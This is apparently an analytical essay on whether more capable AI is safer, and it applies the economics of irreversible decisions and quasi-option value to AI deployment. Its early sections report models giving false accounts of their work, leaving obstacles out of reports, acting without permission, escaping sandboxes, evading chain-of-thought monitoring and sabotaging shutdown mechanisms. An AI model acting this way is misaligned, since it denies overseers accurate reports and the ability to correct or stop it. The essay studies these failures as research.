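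OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but abandoned the release on 28 September, after internal tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, including by giving false accounts of what it had and hadn't done. The model also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

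Mint also reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to giving up when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to choose between making a model more persistent and keeping it within its permissions. This bears directly on steps 1 and 2. A user who leaves a model alone with a hard job wants it to persist past obstacles, but some obstacles were put there deliberately. The persistence that made the model better at its tasks also made it worse at stopping.

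OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It scored 9 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific work, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), says the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some of them. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. His conclusion would follow if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, but we can't tell from equal scores whether it does.

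### Experiments with a shutdown order

A smaller group of experiments tests resistance to correction in the strict sense. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models a simple task in an environment with a shutdown mechanism. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the mechanism to finish the task, even when instructed not to interfere with it. In some cases they did so up to 97% of the time.

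*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* extends the work to thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Resistance differed greatly between models and depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was, and on where it appeared. Models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing rules, than when it came from the user. The researchers found this surprising, since one would hope that models obey the system prompt more.

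This is evidence of resistance only to the extent that the models understood what people wanted. According to BlueDot Impact, which hosted a small replication, researchers at Google DeepMind argued that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than self-preservation does. A model told both to finish a task and to allow shutdown has to guess which instruction comes first. The experimenters responded by telling the models that allowing shutdown took priority over any other instruction. This mostly lowered the rate of resistance but didn't bring it to zero, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Ambiguity therefore seems to account for much of the effect, but not all of it.

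In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, an earlier post on the experiments, the researchers asked models to explain what they had done. Many acknowledged the sabotage and said they had needed to complete the task, which fits Russell's remark about fetching the coffee. But others gave false accounts, so none of these explanations is strong evidence of a motive.

A study from April 2026 tested a variant in which the model had to shut down a different AI system. According to Toback's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026), researchers at two Californian universities tested seven leading models, and in one scenario a fictional company ordered Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server that another AI depended on. The researchers reported that models defied such orders to protect the other system. Self-preservation wouldn't explain this result, since the model's own survival wasn't at stake.

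None of these experiments isolates capability from training method, because they compare finished commercial models that differ in size, data and training. A commenter on *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* pointed out that recent models were probably trained on far more writing about AI systems that refuse to shut down, so they might resist more for that reason alone. Researchers could isolate capability by training models of several sizes on the same data, giving each the same safety training, and testing whether resistance rises or falls with size.

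### Knowing what people want and acting on it

The hopeful reading of the 2026 results is that understanding people is a capability. Someone who tells a model to clear out an old folder leaves most of what she cares about unsaid, including that she wants to keep her tax records. The better a model is at inferring such wishes, the less often it will follow an instruction literally when the person meant something else.

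Some of the evidence fits the idea that greater capability can make a model safer. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 behaved better than the previous Sonnet on most measures, but not as well as the more capable Opus and Mythos models. Mythos Preview refused more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones, which requires understanding requests well enough to tell the two apart.

However, the worst failures of Mythos Preview don't look like misunderstandings. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during unwanted actions and regularly found signs that it represented them as rule-breaking or concealment while taking them. Unlike the robots in the simulations by Milli and colleagues, which failed because they could not represent something the human cared about, Mythos Preview could represent the rule and broke it anyway, apparently because it gave too much weight to finishing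 the task. Making it better at understanding what people want would not fix that. Changes to its training seem to have helped, since the final version behaved much better than the early ones.

Redwood Research gives three reasons for expecting risk to grow with capability. Two of them, wider permissions and greater skill, are visible in these releases. Anthropic looked in Mythos Preview for signs of the third, a model secretly working against its developers, and found no significant evidence of coherent hidden goals. Redwood expects such goals to become plausible (a chance above 5%) well before the overall danger is high. If models keep reasoning in text that people can read, Redwood is less confident of this order and thinks the danger would be substantially lower. OpenAI found that Astra is harder to monitor, which is worrying mainly because it weakens a condition of this more optimistic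 forecast.

Step 3 therefore still holds for real systems, in a narrower form. Failures are becoming less frequent in most tests, and a failure could almost certainly do more damage now, but nobody has measured the two effects on a common scale. Whether greater capability makes models safer overall may also change from one release to the next. Anthropic thought that risk had risen with Mythos Preview even though behaviour had improved, while OpenAI found that behaviour had got worse in important respects with GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer who assumes that the next model will continue the last one's trend could overestimate or underestimate its risk.

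### Why fewer failures can mean a worse one

Good behaviour also changes what people do with a model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview wider permissions and checked on it less often because it had been so reliable. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne build a general argument on an effect of this type. Their climber, who is certain to fall and should therefore get no chalk, has a less rigid counterpart that replaces most of the certainties with expectations:

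1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

It follows that we shouldn't take safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle in which anyone who finds the conclusion absurd has to say which premise is false.

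One reply is that safety might improve faster than danger grows. If each failure does ten times more damage in the next generation of models, the failure rate has to fall more than tenfold for the average harm to go down. Between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, the sandbox rate fell by a factor of nearly 13. We don't know whether that was enough, because we don't know how much the potential damage grew in the meantime. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep up for long. They argue that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that each step towards perfection is harder than the one before, whereas doing damage requires no precision. This seems right about the last fraction of a percent, but it is less convincing about a fall from 39% to 3%, where there was obviously room for ordinary improvement.

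Another reply is that people learn from failures, but this depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Cappelen and colleagues suggest counting only events directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, and none of the 2026 incidents comes close to that. If smaller failures come first, people can use them to make the large one less likely. The argument's first premise rules this out, because it states that the large failure will happen anyway. Without that premise, a safety measure that would make a failure worse may still be worth having if it sufficiently reduces the chance of one.

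A company can still lose the whole gain in safety if it responds to each drop in the failure rate by giving the model more work with less supervision. That is a deployment decision, and the company could decide differently.

### Failures that people could still correct

The failures of 2026 also test step 4, the claim that the harm from resistance to correction can be irreversible. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic found four incidents in which its models reached the open internet during evaluations that should have been offline. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training also got online when it shouldn't have.

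People found these failures, responded to them, and kept the power to stop and change the systems. After the July incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and it held back certain larger training runs until late August. After the September incident, it stopped training, evaluations and tool use with its most powerful models until it had added precautions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that it resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. OpenAI could also still decline to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved after seeing worse behaviour in tests.

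Nobody can be sure of retrieving details that a model has posted on a public website, and a company can't undo a breach of a victim's systems, so these harms were partly irreversible in the ordinary sense. But loss of control, the harm that step 4 is about, did not occur.

This record gives only limited support for optimism about later systems. Suppose the few dozen incidents that Anthropic saw with Mythos Preview were 36 independent failures, none of which led to a permanent loss of control. If each had an 8% chance of doing so, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none. So we can't rule out a fairly high chance per failure from the count alone. For Mythos Preview, we also know some details of the incidents. In the sandbox escape, for example, the model showed no ability to reach its own weights, the numerical parameters it would have needed to run independently of Anthropic.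 That makes 8% look far too high for this model, but we can't infer much from it about a successor with more skill and more access.

The record also contains only the failures that someone noticed. Anthropic searched a very large set of test transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. It reports finding the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding the known incidents again suggests that the search can catch conspicuous failures, but it is weaker evidence that the search would catch one a capable model had tried to hide, particularly because another Claude model did much of the checking.

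Even a very low failure rate is only limited reassurance if a single failure could be permanent. Average damage is a reasonable guide to risk when people can repair the damage and continue, but when they can't recover, what matters is whether a failure ever happens. If each task carries a one-in-a-million chance of a permanent loss of control, a million tasks carry a 63% chance of at least one. Halving the rate would only double the number of tasks needed to reach the same total risk.

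In September, OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. That was soon enough for a model that had reached a public chatbot. A faster or better-hidden failure would leave less time, and OpenAI's tests suggest its newer models are getting better at evading this monitoring.

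## A dam in a wild canyon: where quasi-option value comes from

People kept control of the AI systems that failed in 2026, so we can't learn from those failures how much weight to give a permanent loss before it happens. Economists studied that problem in the 1960s and 1970s, when the case was a dam that would permanently destroy a wild canyon. They concluded that a project nobody can undo should need a larger expected benefit to go ahead if people will know more about its value later. Quasi-option value measures how much larger that benefit should be.

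### Hells Canyon

Hells Canyon, on the Snake River in the north-western United States, is the deepest gorge in North America. While one power company was still building three dams there, rival groups proposed another downstream, and the Federal Power Commission chose between the groups. According to the economist Banzhaf's history of the case, the Supreme Court sent the decision back in 1967 and told the commission to ask whether anyone should build a dam there at all, and whether building later might serve the public better than building at once.

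John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, testified before the commission in 1969. In a 1958 book, he and a co-author had compared plans for damming the same canyon by the electricity, flood control and navigation they would provide, and treated the value of wilderness as outside economics. By 1967 he was arguing that the costs of building in a wild place include the loss of that place. He also pointed out that people who preserve a canyon can still dam it later, but can't get it back once they do.

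Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, explain why demolishing the dam wouldn't do much to restore the canyon. Sediment collects behind the dam, and the waterlogged banks may slide when the water level drops, so different plants and animals would settle on the changed ground. They make the same point about the geysers of Yellowstone National Park. A government that protects the geysers can later decide to use their heat to generate electricity, but doing so would eventually stop the geysers, and nobody could restart them. They extend the argument to damage that people could repair only at excessive cost or over a very long time, so it doesn't require strict irreversibility.

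Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, used figures from Krutilla's testimony to compare building the new dam with leaving the canyon as it was. By the usual method, which held both values constant over time, the dam was worth about $2.9 million a year and the fishing and hunting it would displace were worth about $0.9 million. But Fisher and colleagues expected the dam's advantage to shrink as other ways of generating electricity became cheaper, and the canyon's value to grow as more people wanted to visit wilderness. With these trends included and future benefits discounted at 9% a year, the canyon had to be worth only about $80,000 in its first year to beat the dam over the long run, one-eleventh of the $0.9 million estimate.

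This analysis relied on irreversibility but not on learning. It treated both trends as known, so waiting would bring no new information, and it implied that the dam should go ahead immediately or never. A planner who thinks the forecasts may be wrong can also leave the canyon alone for now and decide when more is known.

### What averages leave out

Two 1974 papers worked out the value of that option. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the development of wild land. Henry, in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests.

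Planners often deal with uncertainty by replacing each unknown quantity with its average and then choosing the project with the highest total. Henry proved that this leads to irreversible decisions too often, even when the planner is indifferent to risk, meaning that she cares only about the average outcome. The averages leave out her ability to act on later news if she has not yet built.

A simple example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose there are two periods of ten years each. In each period, the dam brings a net gain of g if the electricity turns out to be worth more than the canyon, and a net loss of l if the canyon turns out to be worth more. The planner gives the loss a probability of p. Leaving the canyon alone has a value of 0.

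If she will never learn anything more, building now is worth 2[(1 − p)g − pl] on average. She should build if this is positive, which happens when p is below g/(g + l).

Now suppose that researchers will discover during the first period which case is true, whether or not anyone builds. If she waits, she will build in the second period only if the dam is good, so waiting is worth (1 − p)g. If she builds now, she can't use the discovery, because the dam is there to stay. Building now is better only if

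2[(1 − p)g − pl] > (1 − p)g

which simplifies to p < g/(g + 2l). The loss now counts twice because she could have avoided the second period's loss by waiting.

If g and l are both 10, the threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/3:

| Chance that the dam is a mistake | Build now | Wait, learn nothing | Wait and learn | Best choice with learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 | 6 | 8 | build now |
| 40% | 4 | 2 | 6 | wait |
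| 50% | 0 | 0 | 5 | wait |
| 60% | −4 | 0 | 4 | wait |

At 40%, the dam is more likely to be good than bad and has a positive average value. The planner should still wait, because waiting gives up an average gain of 2 in the first period but avoids an average loss of 4 in the second.

If she could remove the dam at no cost once she learned the truth, the threshold would go back to g/(g + l). She would then do equally well in the second period whether or not she had built in the first, so only the first period's average gain would matter. The threshold is also g/(g + l) if the dam is irreversible but she will never learn anything. An OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis lists the opportunity to learn as a third requirement, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

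### The definition

Quasi-option value compares two versions of not building. Let V̂(0) be the average total value of not building now when the planner will learn the truth before the second period, and V*(0) the average total value of not building now when she won't. Fisher and Krutilla define quasi-option value as the difference:

quasi-option value = V̂(0) − V*(0)

The first-period benefits are the same in both and cancel out. If B₀ is the second-period value of an undammed canyon and B₁ the second-period value of a dammed one, what remains is

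E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

This value can't be negative, because choosing after the facts are known is at least as good on average as choosing before. For the same reason, the robot in the off-switch game never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human.

In the dam example, the quasi-option value is the smaller of pl and (1 − p)g. If the planner would otherwise build in the second period, she avoids the average loss, pl, by learning. If she would otherwise leave the canyon alone, she gets the average gain, (1 − p)g, by learning. The quasi-option value is highest at p = 1/2, where both amounts are 5.

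In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) describe quasi-option value as a notional tax on development. At p = 40%, a planner who ignores learning would build, because the dam is worth 4 and not building is worth 2. A tax of 4 reduces the dam's value to 0, so she waits. At p = 20%, a tax of 2 reduces the dam's value from 12 to 10, but she still builds because not building is worth only 6. Arrow and Fisher likewise wrote in their original paper that an action's irreversibility "does not mean that it should not be undertaken".

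The tax corrects a calculation that left out learning. A planner who has already compared "build now" with "wait and learn" has included the quasi-option value and shouldn't add it again. Likewise, someone who argues for slower AI development by estimating what we would learn from a delay shouldn't add a separate benefit for keeping options open.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, estimated a quasi-option value for a remote tract of land in Mexico. A wild perennial relative of maize grows there, whereas cultivated maize must be replanted every year. Breeders might use the wild plant to develop a cheaper crop, but only if the land stays wild. Using a simplified model of the American maize market and partly invented probabilities, they gave preservation a 25% chance of producing any future benefit. The expected future benefit was $0.76 billion from preserving the land and $3.11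 billion from developing it. Preservation still had a quasi-option value of $0.33 billion, so to be worthwhile, immediate development would have to bring at least that much more in present benefits than preservation.

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that quasi-option value can differ from what a planner should pay for information. At p = 40% in the dam example, a planner who expects no information builds and gets 4, while one who expects to learn waits and gets 6, so the information is worth 2. The quasi-option value is 4 because it compares waiting with learning to waiting without it, even though nobody would choose to wait without learning. At p = 20% the information is worth nothing, since the planner builds now either way, but the quasi-option value is still 2. Quasi-option value is therefore the value of information given that nobody builds yet,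 and it is never smaller than the value of information when the planner is also free to build now.

### Risk aversion and the investor's option

Quasi-option value doesn't depend on risk aversion, which is the willingness to accept a lower average to avoid a wide spread of outcomes. At p = 40%, building now offers a 60% chance of gaining 20 and a 40% chance of losing 20. Waiting offers a 60% chance of gaining 10 and a 40% chance of getting nothing. Waiting has a higher average as well as a smaller spread, so even a planner who is indifferent to risk chooses it.

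The two motives lead to different decisions if waiting brings no new information. The risk-neutral planner then builds at once, while a sufficiently risk-averse planner never builds. Quasi-option value can justify postponing a project until the facts are known, but it gives no reason to refuse a project whose risks nobody will ever understand better.

Environmental economists also used "option value" for something that does depend on risk aversion. It is what a cautious person would pay, beyond the average benefit she expects, to make sure she could visit a wilderness later. This value can be negative, because preserving the wilderness has risks too, such as floods or power cuts that a dam would have prevented.

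Investors use a third concept, the value of being able to postpone an investment rather than having to invest now or never. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set it out in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argues that this value is formally equivalent to quasi-option value. In the dam example, both are 4 at p = 60%. But at p = 40%, the freedom to postpone is worth 2 (6 minus 4), while the quasi-option value is 4. Fisher's derivation cancels terms that are equal only if the planner would decline to build now whether or not she expected to learn. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, treats the two values as separate concepts, which is safer when the exact values matter.

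### The same calculation for a more capable AI

A developer deciding whether to deploy a more capable AI model now or one period later faces a similar choice. Let p be the probability that the harmful effect of greater capability outweighs the helpful one, l the loss per period if it does, and g the gain per period if it doesn't. Suppose that waiting one period reveals which effect is larger and that nobody can withdraw the model once it is deployed.

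If g and l are both 10, the thresholds are again 1/2 and 1/3. A developer who is 80% confident that the new model is safer has a p of 20% and should deploy it now, even though waiting would reveal the truth and a mistake would be permanent.

A loss of control would probably do much more harm per period than a good model would do good. With g = 10 and l = 100, the threshold is 1/11 (about 9%) without learning and 1/21 (just under 5%) with it. Most of the extra caution comes from the size of the loss. Raising l from 10 to 100 cuts the threshold from 50% to 9%, and the prospect of learning before an irreversible step then cuts it roughly in half. The developer with a p of 20% shouldn't deploy with or without learning. Learning changes the decision only if p is between about 5% and 9%.

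Two periods may be too few to represent a permanent loss. If the gains and losses continue for n periods and waiting one period still reveals the truth, the threshold becomes g/(g + nl). With ten periods and the same g and l, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. If the periods go on forever and each counts for about 5% less than the one before, n is effectively 21 and the threshold is about 0.5%.

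The threshold gets very low, but it stays above zero as long as the total loss is finite. The model therefore supports the weak version of the argument, that an irreversible step should clear a higher bar, but not the strong version, that caution is the better choice whatever the sizes of the risk and the benefit. The strong version would require an infinite loss, which sets the threshold at zero. Any realistic test leaves some doubt, and an infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. The developer could then never deploy, however good the evidence became, and the gains would be lost rather than postponed.

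The example also shows the value of being able to stop. If the developer can always withdraw a bad model after one period, the threshold with l = 100 rises from 1/21 back to 1/11. If withdrawal works 90% of the time, the threshold is 1/12, so fairly reliable withdrawal is nearly as good as perfect withdrawal. But it has to work 90% of the time on harmful models, which are the most likely to resist it. A procedure that engineers have tested only on well-behaved models may therefore work much less often when they need it.

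Protection is a separate benefit of waiting. Suppose that g and l are both 10, p is 40%, and nobody will discover whether the model is dangerous, but a period of safety research would turn half of the bad cases into good ones. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, compared with 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 for deploying now. Waiting for perfect information would also be worth 6, but here none of the gain from waiting is quasi-option value.

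All these figures assume that waiting forfeits only one period of gains. If delay does irreversible harm, as Bostrom argues when he counts the people who would die in the meantime, the calculation should include that harm.

### When better information changes little, or favours speed

Information is rarely perfect. Suppose again that g and l are 10 and p is 40%, and that the developer can wait for a safety test that is equally reliable for good and bad models. Waiting is worth 6 if the test is always right, 5 if it is right 90% of the time, and 3 if it is right 70% of the time. Deploying now is worth 4, so a delay is justified for the 90% test but not for the 70% test.

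A test can also be too weak to change the decision. At p = 20%, an alarm from the 70% test raises the probability that the model is bad to only 37%. This is below the 50% at which the developer would hold back in the last period, so it would deploy the model whatever the test showed, and the quasi-option value is zero. If models behave better when they recognise a test, as the 2026 releases may have done, the tests are less reliable than they look and waiting for them is worth less.

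Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, proves a general result of this kind for wild land. The better the information a planner expects to receive, the less land she should develop now. If the information could not change her later decision, the amount stays the same. Greater initial uncertainty about the land's value also raises the tax on development. The proof adapts the economist Larry Epstein's 1980 approach. It depends on the fact that developing an extra acre today hurts the planner if she later wants it back but makes no difference if she would have developed it anyway.

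Irreversibility doesn't always favor more restraint. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from Resources for the Future, treats Epstein's condition as sufficient for more restraint and argues that the condition applies more widely than economists had thought. But the paper also finds that the result fails when people are unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

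An extreme case shows why. A village has 12 trees and insists on equal benefits in both periods. Each tree it cuts now gives 1 unit of benefit. If each tree it leaves standing will also give 1 unit later, the village cuts 6. If research is certain to double the later benefit of each standing tree, the village cuts 8 now, two more than without the research, because the remaining 4 will provide 8 units later. An AI developer might similarly take more risk today because it expects better safety methods to make later caution more effective.

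In the dam example, the planner must develop all of the canyon or none of it, but planners can often develop part of an area. Fisher and Krutilla report Hanemann's finding that if the planner can choose any amount in between, the prospect of learning doesn't always reduce how much she should develop at first. It does in several special cases, such as when the land divides into parcels and the value of developing each one doesn't depend on what happens to the others. This independence is doubtful for an ecosystem, and probably also for AI, since a company that deploys a model in one part of its business may change the risk in the rest.

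### Information that only building can produce

The dam example assumes that researchers learn equally fast whether or not anyone builds the dam. In 1984 the economist A. Myrick Freeman examined the opposite case, in which nobody learns anything without some development. Fisher and Hanemann replied in 1985. They rejected his claim that quasi-option value can be negative, arguing that he had confused it with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. But they agreed that the case for some development becomes stronger if only development produces information.

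Suppose the dam has an 80% chance of being a mistake, and g and l are both 10. Building it at full size is worth −12 on average, while doing nothing is worth 0 and reveals nothing. Suppose the planner can also develop a tenth of the canyon as an irreversible pilot, with a tenth of the gains and losses, and that this reveals whether developing the rest would be a mistake. The pilot itself loses 1.2 on average, but the chance to develop the remaining nine-tenths if that turns out to be worthwhile is worth 1.8. The planner should therefore run the pilot, even though it will probably turn out to be a permanent mistake.

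If the planner had to develop half the canyon to learn the same thing, the pilot would lose 6 and the chance to develop the other half would be worth only 1. She should then leave the canyon alone. Freeman assumed that any development at all would reveal everything. Fisher and Hanemann reply that the right policy depends on how much development is needed to get the information.

They also doubt that Freeman's case is typical. An oil company has to drill exploratory wells to learn whether there is enough oil under the Californian seabed to be worth extracting. But the main unknown about wild land is usually the value of what development would destroy, such as plants that might yield medicines. Biologists can study those plants without clearing the land, and clearing it might destroy them.

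Even when development produces information, the information can come too late. Fisher and Krutilla's example is chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigerators that damage the ozone layer. Most of the gas escapes only after people scrap the refrigerators, and the resulting skin cancers take even longer to appear. By the time anyone measures the harm, many more refrigerators are in use and will leak later. It is also impossible to run the experiment on a small, separate piece of the atmosphere.

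Sometimes people don't know whether a step is irreversible. Fisher and Krutilla cite a 1976 result by the economists Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser that it can be worth developing a little to find out. For AI, this would mean using a model on a scale at which a failure would do limited harm, then testing whether people can still withdraw it after some time. Such a test is useful only if the trial resembles wider use, and a model that is easy to remove from one office might be much harder to remove from an economy that depends on it.

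## Three models of AI adoption: does waiting teach us anything?

Economists disagree about how much we can learn about AI's dangers without using it. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that we learn about the danger over time, whether or not anyone adopts AI. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that we learn about it only through use. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both kinds of learning. These assumptions can lead to very different speeds of adoption, even when people agree on the likelihood and severity of harm. None of the three models describes a system that resists correction, so we also have to ask which assumption fits that danger.

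### A danger that reveals itself with time

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If the disaster comes, each sector using the new technology has a probability η (eta) of being unable to switch back, in which case the damage is permanent. The sectors that can switch back return to the old technology.

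Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but every year without one makes it less likely. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the probability starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. The probability falls to 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to 3% after 40. Wider adoption doesn't speed up this learning. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this for simplicity, but they also defend it on the grounds that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widespread.

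In the simplest version of the model, a sector should use the new technology when

New − Old > p × λ × η × [Old/(r − gₒ) + (d − 1) × New/(r − gₙ)]

"New" and "Old" are what the sector would produce per year with each technology, so the left side is the yearly gain from using the new one. The right side is the average yearly loss from the risk of disaster:

- p is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all.
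- λ (lambda) is the rate at which it arrives if it is coming, 5% a year in the example.
- η is the chance that the sector is then stuck, 50% in the example.
- Old/(r − gₒ) is the present value of everything the sector could have produced by returning to the old technology. Here r is the discount rate and gₒ is the old technology's growth rate.
- (d − 1) × New/(r − gₙ) is the present value of the damage, where d is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output and gₙ is that technology's growth rate. The 1 comes off because a stuck sector still produces something.

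As years pass without a disaster, the estimated probability of one, p, falls and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows, so more sectors meet the condition for adoption. The sectors with the least potential for damage adopt first. Adoption should therefore be gradual, and it typically speeds up once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

Suppose that 30 years have passed without a disaster, and that in one sector the damage would be twice the new technology's output. The discount rate is 4% and the old technology grows by 2% a year. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, the sector gains 0.20 a year from using it, in units of the old technology's output, and the expected loss is 0.18, so the sector should adopt it. If the new technology grows by 3.8%, the gain is 0.72 but the expected loss is 1.20, so the sector should keep waiting. The expected loss is 6.7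 times as large with the faster technology, while the gain is only 3.6 times as large, because the damage would grow by 3.8% a year and discounting at 4% would barely reduce it.

The same calculation for all sectors, with damage ranging from one to five times output, gives the share that should be using the new technology:

| Years without a disaster | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
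|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |

The faster technology is slightly ahead at year 20 because its benefits are larger by then. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that after some date, faster growth always means less adoption, so this lead can't last. In the example, the two technologies start out equally productive, so adoption is slow at first partly because there is little to gain.

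Faster growth slows adoption only where the damage exceeds the new technology's output. But if nobody knows whether the damage will exceed that output, any chance of large damage makes the best delay longer, even when the average damage is small.

The condition treats irreversibility as a probability, η, which suits a technology that people might or might not manage to withdraw. If η were zero, every sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better. In the sector above, the faster technology would be worth adopting at year 30 if the chance of getting stuck with it were below about 30%.

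In the model, getting stuck in one sector doesn't make getting stuck in another more likely. Although this assumption makes no difference to a planner who only adds up average losses, it would matter a great deal to a society that could cope with a harmful technology in its schools or in its banks, but not everywhere at once.

Private firms adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's illustrations, the social damage is four times a sector's output, and the firm bears half of it. With the slower-growing technology, the firm adopts around year 29, while a planner would wait until about year 40. Sectors can also adopt in the wrong order. AI that spreads disinformation might be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for democracy, so a sector that should adopt late could adopt first. A uniform tax can't correct the order,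 but requiring the most dangerous sectors to wait for a fixed period can.

### Almost no adoption of an almost perfect technology

As the new technology's growth rate approaches the discount rate, optimal adoption falls to zero. Acemoglu and Lensman prove this in an appendix to their 2023 working paper by showing that the highest damage worth risking shrinks towards the value of the technology's output. Their model assumes that the damage in every sector is at least that large, so no sector adopts the technology.

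A sector that waits one more year loses only that year's gain, which is limited. A stuck sector suffers damage that grows almost as fast as discounting shrinks it, and the total has no upper limit as the two rates converge. When they are close enough, even a tiny chance of getting stuck outweighs the year's gain. Leaving a technology unused because it is improving so quickly seems wrong, and one could take that conclusion as a refutation of the argument, but the steps leading to it are easy to follow.

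This depends on the sector being stuck forever. Suppose instead that a stuck sector always escapes after 50 years. In the sector from the example, the expected loss falls to 0.15 for the faster technology and 0.10 for the slower one. The gains are still 0.72 and 0.20, so either technology is worth adopting, and the faster one is now clearly the better choice. Fifty years of serious damage, though terrible by ordinary standards, isn't enough to produce the paradox.

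It also depends on the new technology improving whether or not anyone uses it. If it improved only through use, waiting a year would delay all its output by a year. At a discount rate of 4%, that would cost about 4% of the total value, and this cost would also grow without limit as the two rates converged. The assumption that the technology improves without use is doubtful for AI, because companies pay for development partly with revenue from customers and, as Gan points out, AI models can speed up the research that produces their successors.

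The limit is therefore a good reason to doubt that growth can stay constant forever, but a much weaker reason to doubt the comparison between a postponed gain and a permanent loss, which also holds at ordinary growth rates. Loss of control would be permanent, so the assumption that produces the paradox is the one that best fits the argument for caution.

### A danger that shows only through use

Gans keeps the irreversibility but changes how people learn. In the first of two periods, a planner chooses x, the share of all possible AI use to allow. Full use brings a benefit b per period and, if AI is harmful, damage d. If AI is harmful, the chance that anyone notices in the first period is also x, so 40% of full use gives a 40% chance of finding out, and no use gives no chance. If no harm appears, the planner becomes more optimistic.

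Suppose first that the planner can withdraw AI if harm appears. Let p be the prior that AI is harmful and β (beta) the weight on the second period. Full use in the first period reveals the truth, so the planner continues only if AI is safe. Adopting everything at once is then worth

b − pd + β(1 − p)b

which is positive when p is below (1 + β)b/(d + βb). (The 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but setting the value above to zero gives a plus.) With a benefit of 1, damage of 3 and β of 0.9, the cut-off is about 0.49. Without learning it would be b/d, or 0.33.

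A planner who thinks AI is 45% likely to be harmful should therefore adopt it everywhere. She expects to lose 0.35 in the first period, but the chance to continue with a technology she then knows to be safe is worth 0.50. If first-period use is below 39% of full scale, she will be too worried to continue even if no harm appears, so she would bear the expected loss from a trial that couldn't change her decision. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* likewise treats a firm's pilot project as valuable only for its effect on the later decision to deploy.

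Now suppose that whatever the planner adopts is there to stay. If she would go on to full use after a quiet first period, her plan is worth

(x + β)(b − pd) + βp(d − b) × x(1 − x)

The first part is what this plan would be worth if she learned nothing, and the second is the value of learning. With probability px, AI is harmful and the harm shows, so she avoids a net loss of d − b on the share 1 − x that she hasn't yet adopted. The value of learning is zero if she adopts nothing, because she finds out nothing, or if she adopts everything, because she finds out too late to act. It is greatest when she adopts half.

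Partial adoption can therefore be best even though every unit of AI use is equally valuable and equally dangerous. Full adoption at once is optimal only if p is at most b/((1 + β)d − βb), or about 0.21. Above that, the best share is

x = 1/2 + (b − pd)/(2βp(d − b))

until p reaches about 0.375. There the best share drops from 41% to nothing, because even the best trial is no longer worth its permanent cost.

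| Prior that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning through use, reversible | Learning through use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | adopt all | adopt all | adopt all |
| 25% | adopt all | adopt all | adopt 78% |
| 30% | adopt all | adopt all | adopt 59% |
| 35% | adopt none | adopt all | adopt 46% |
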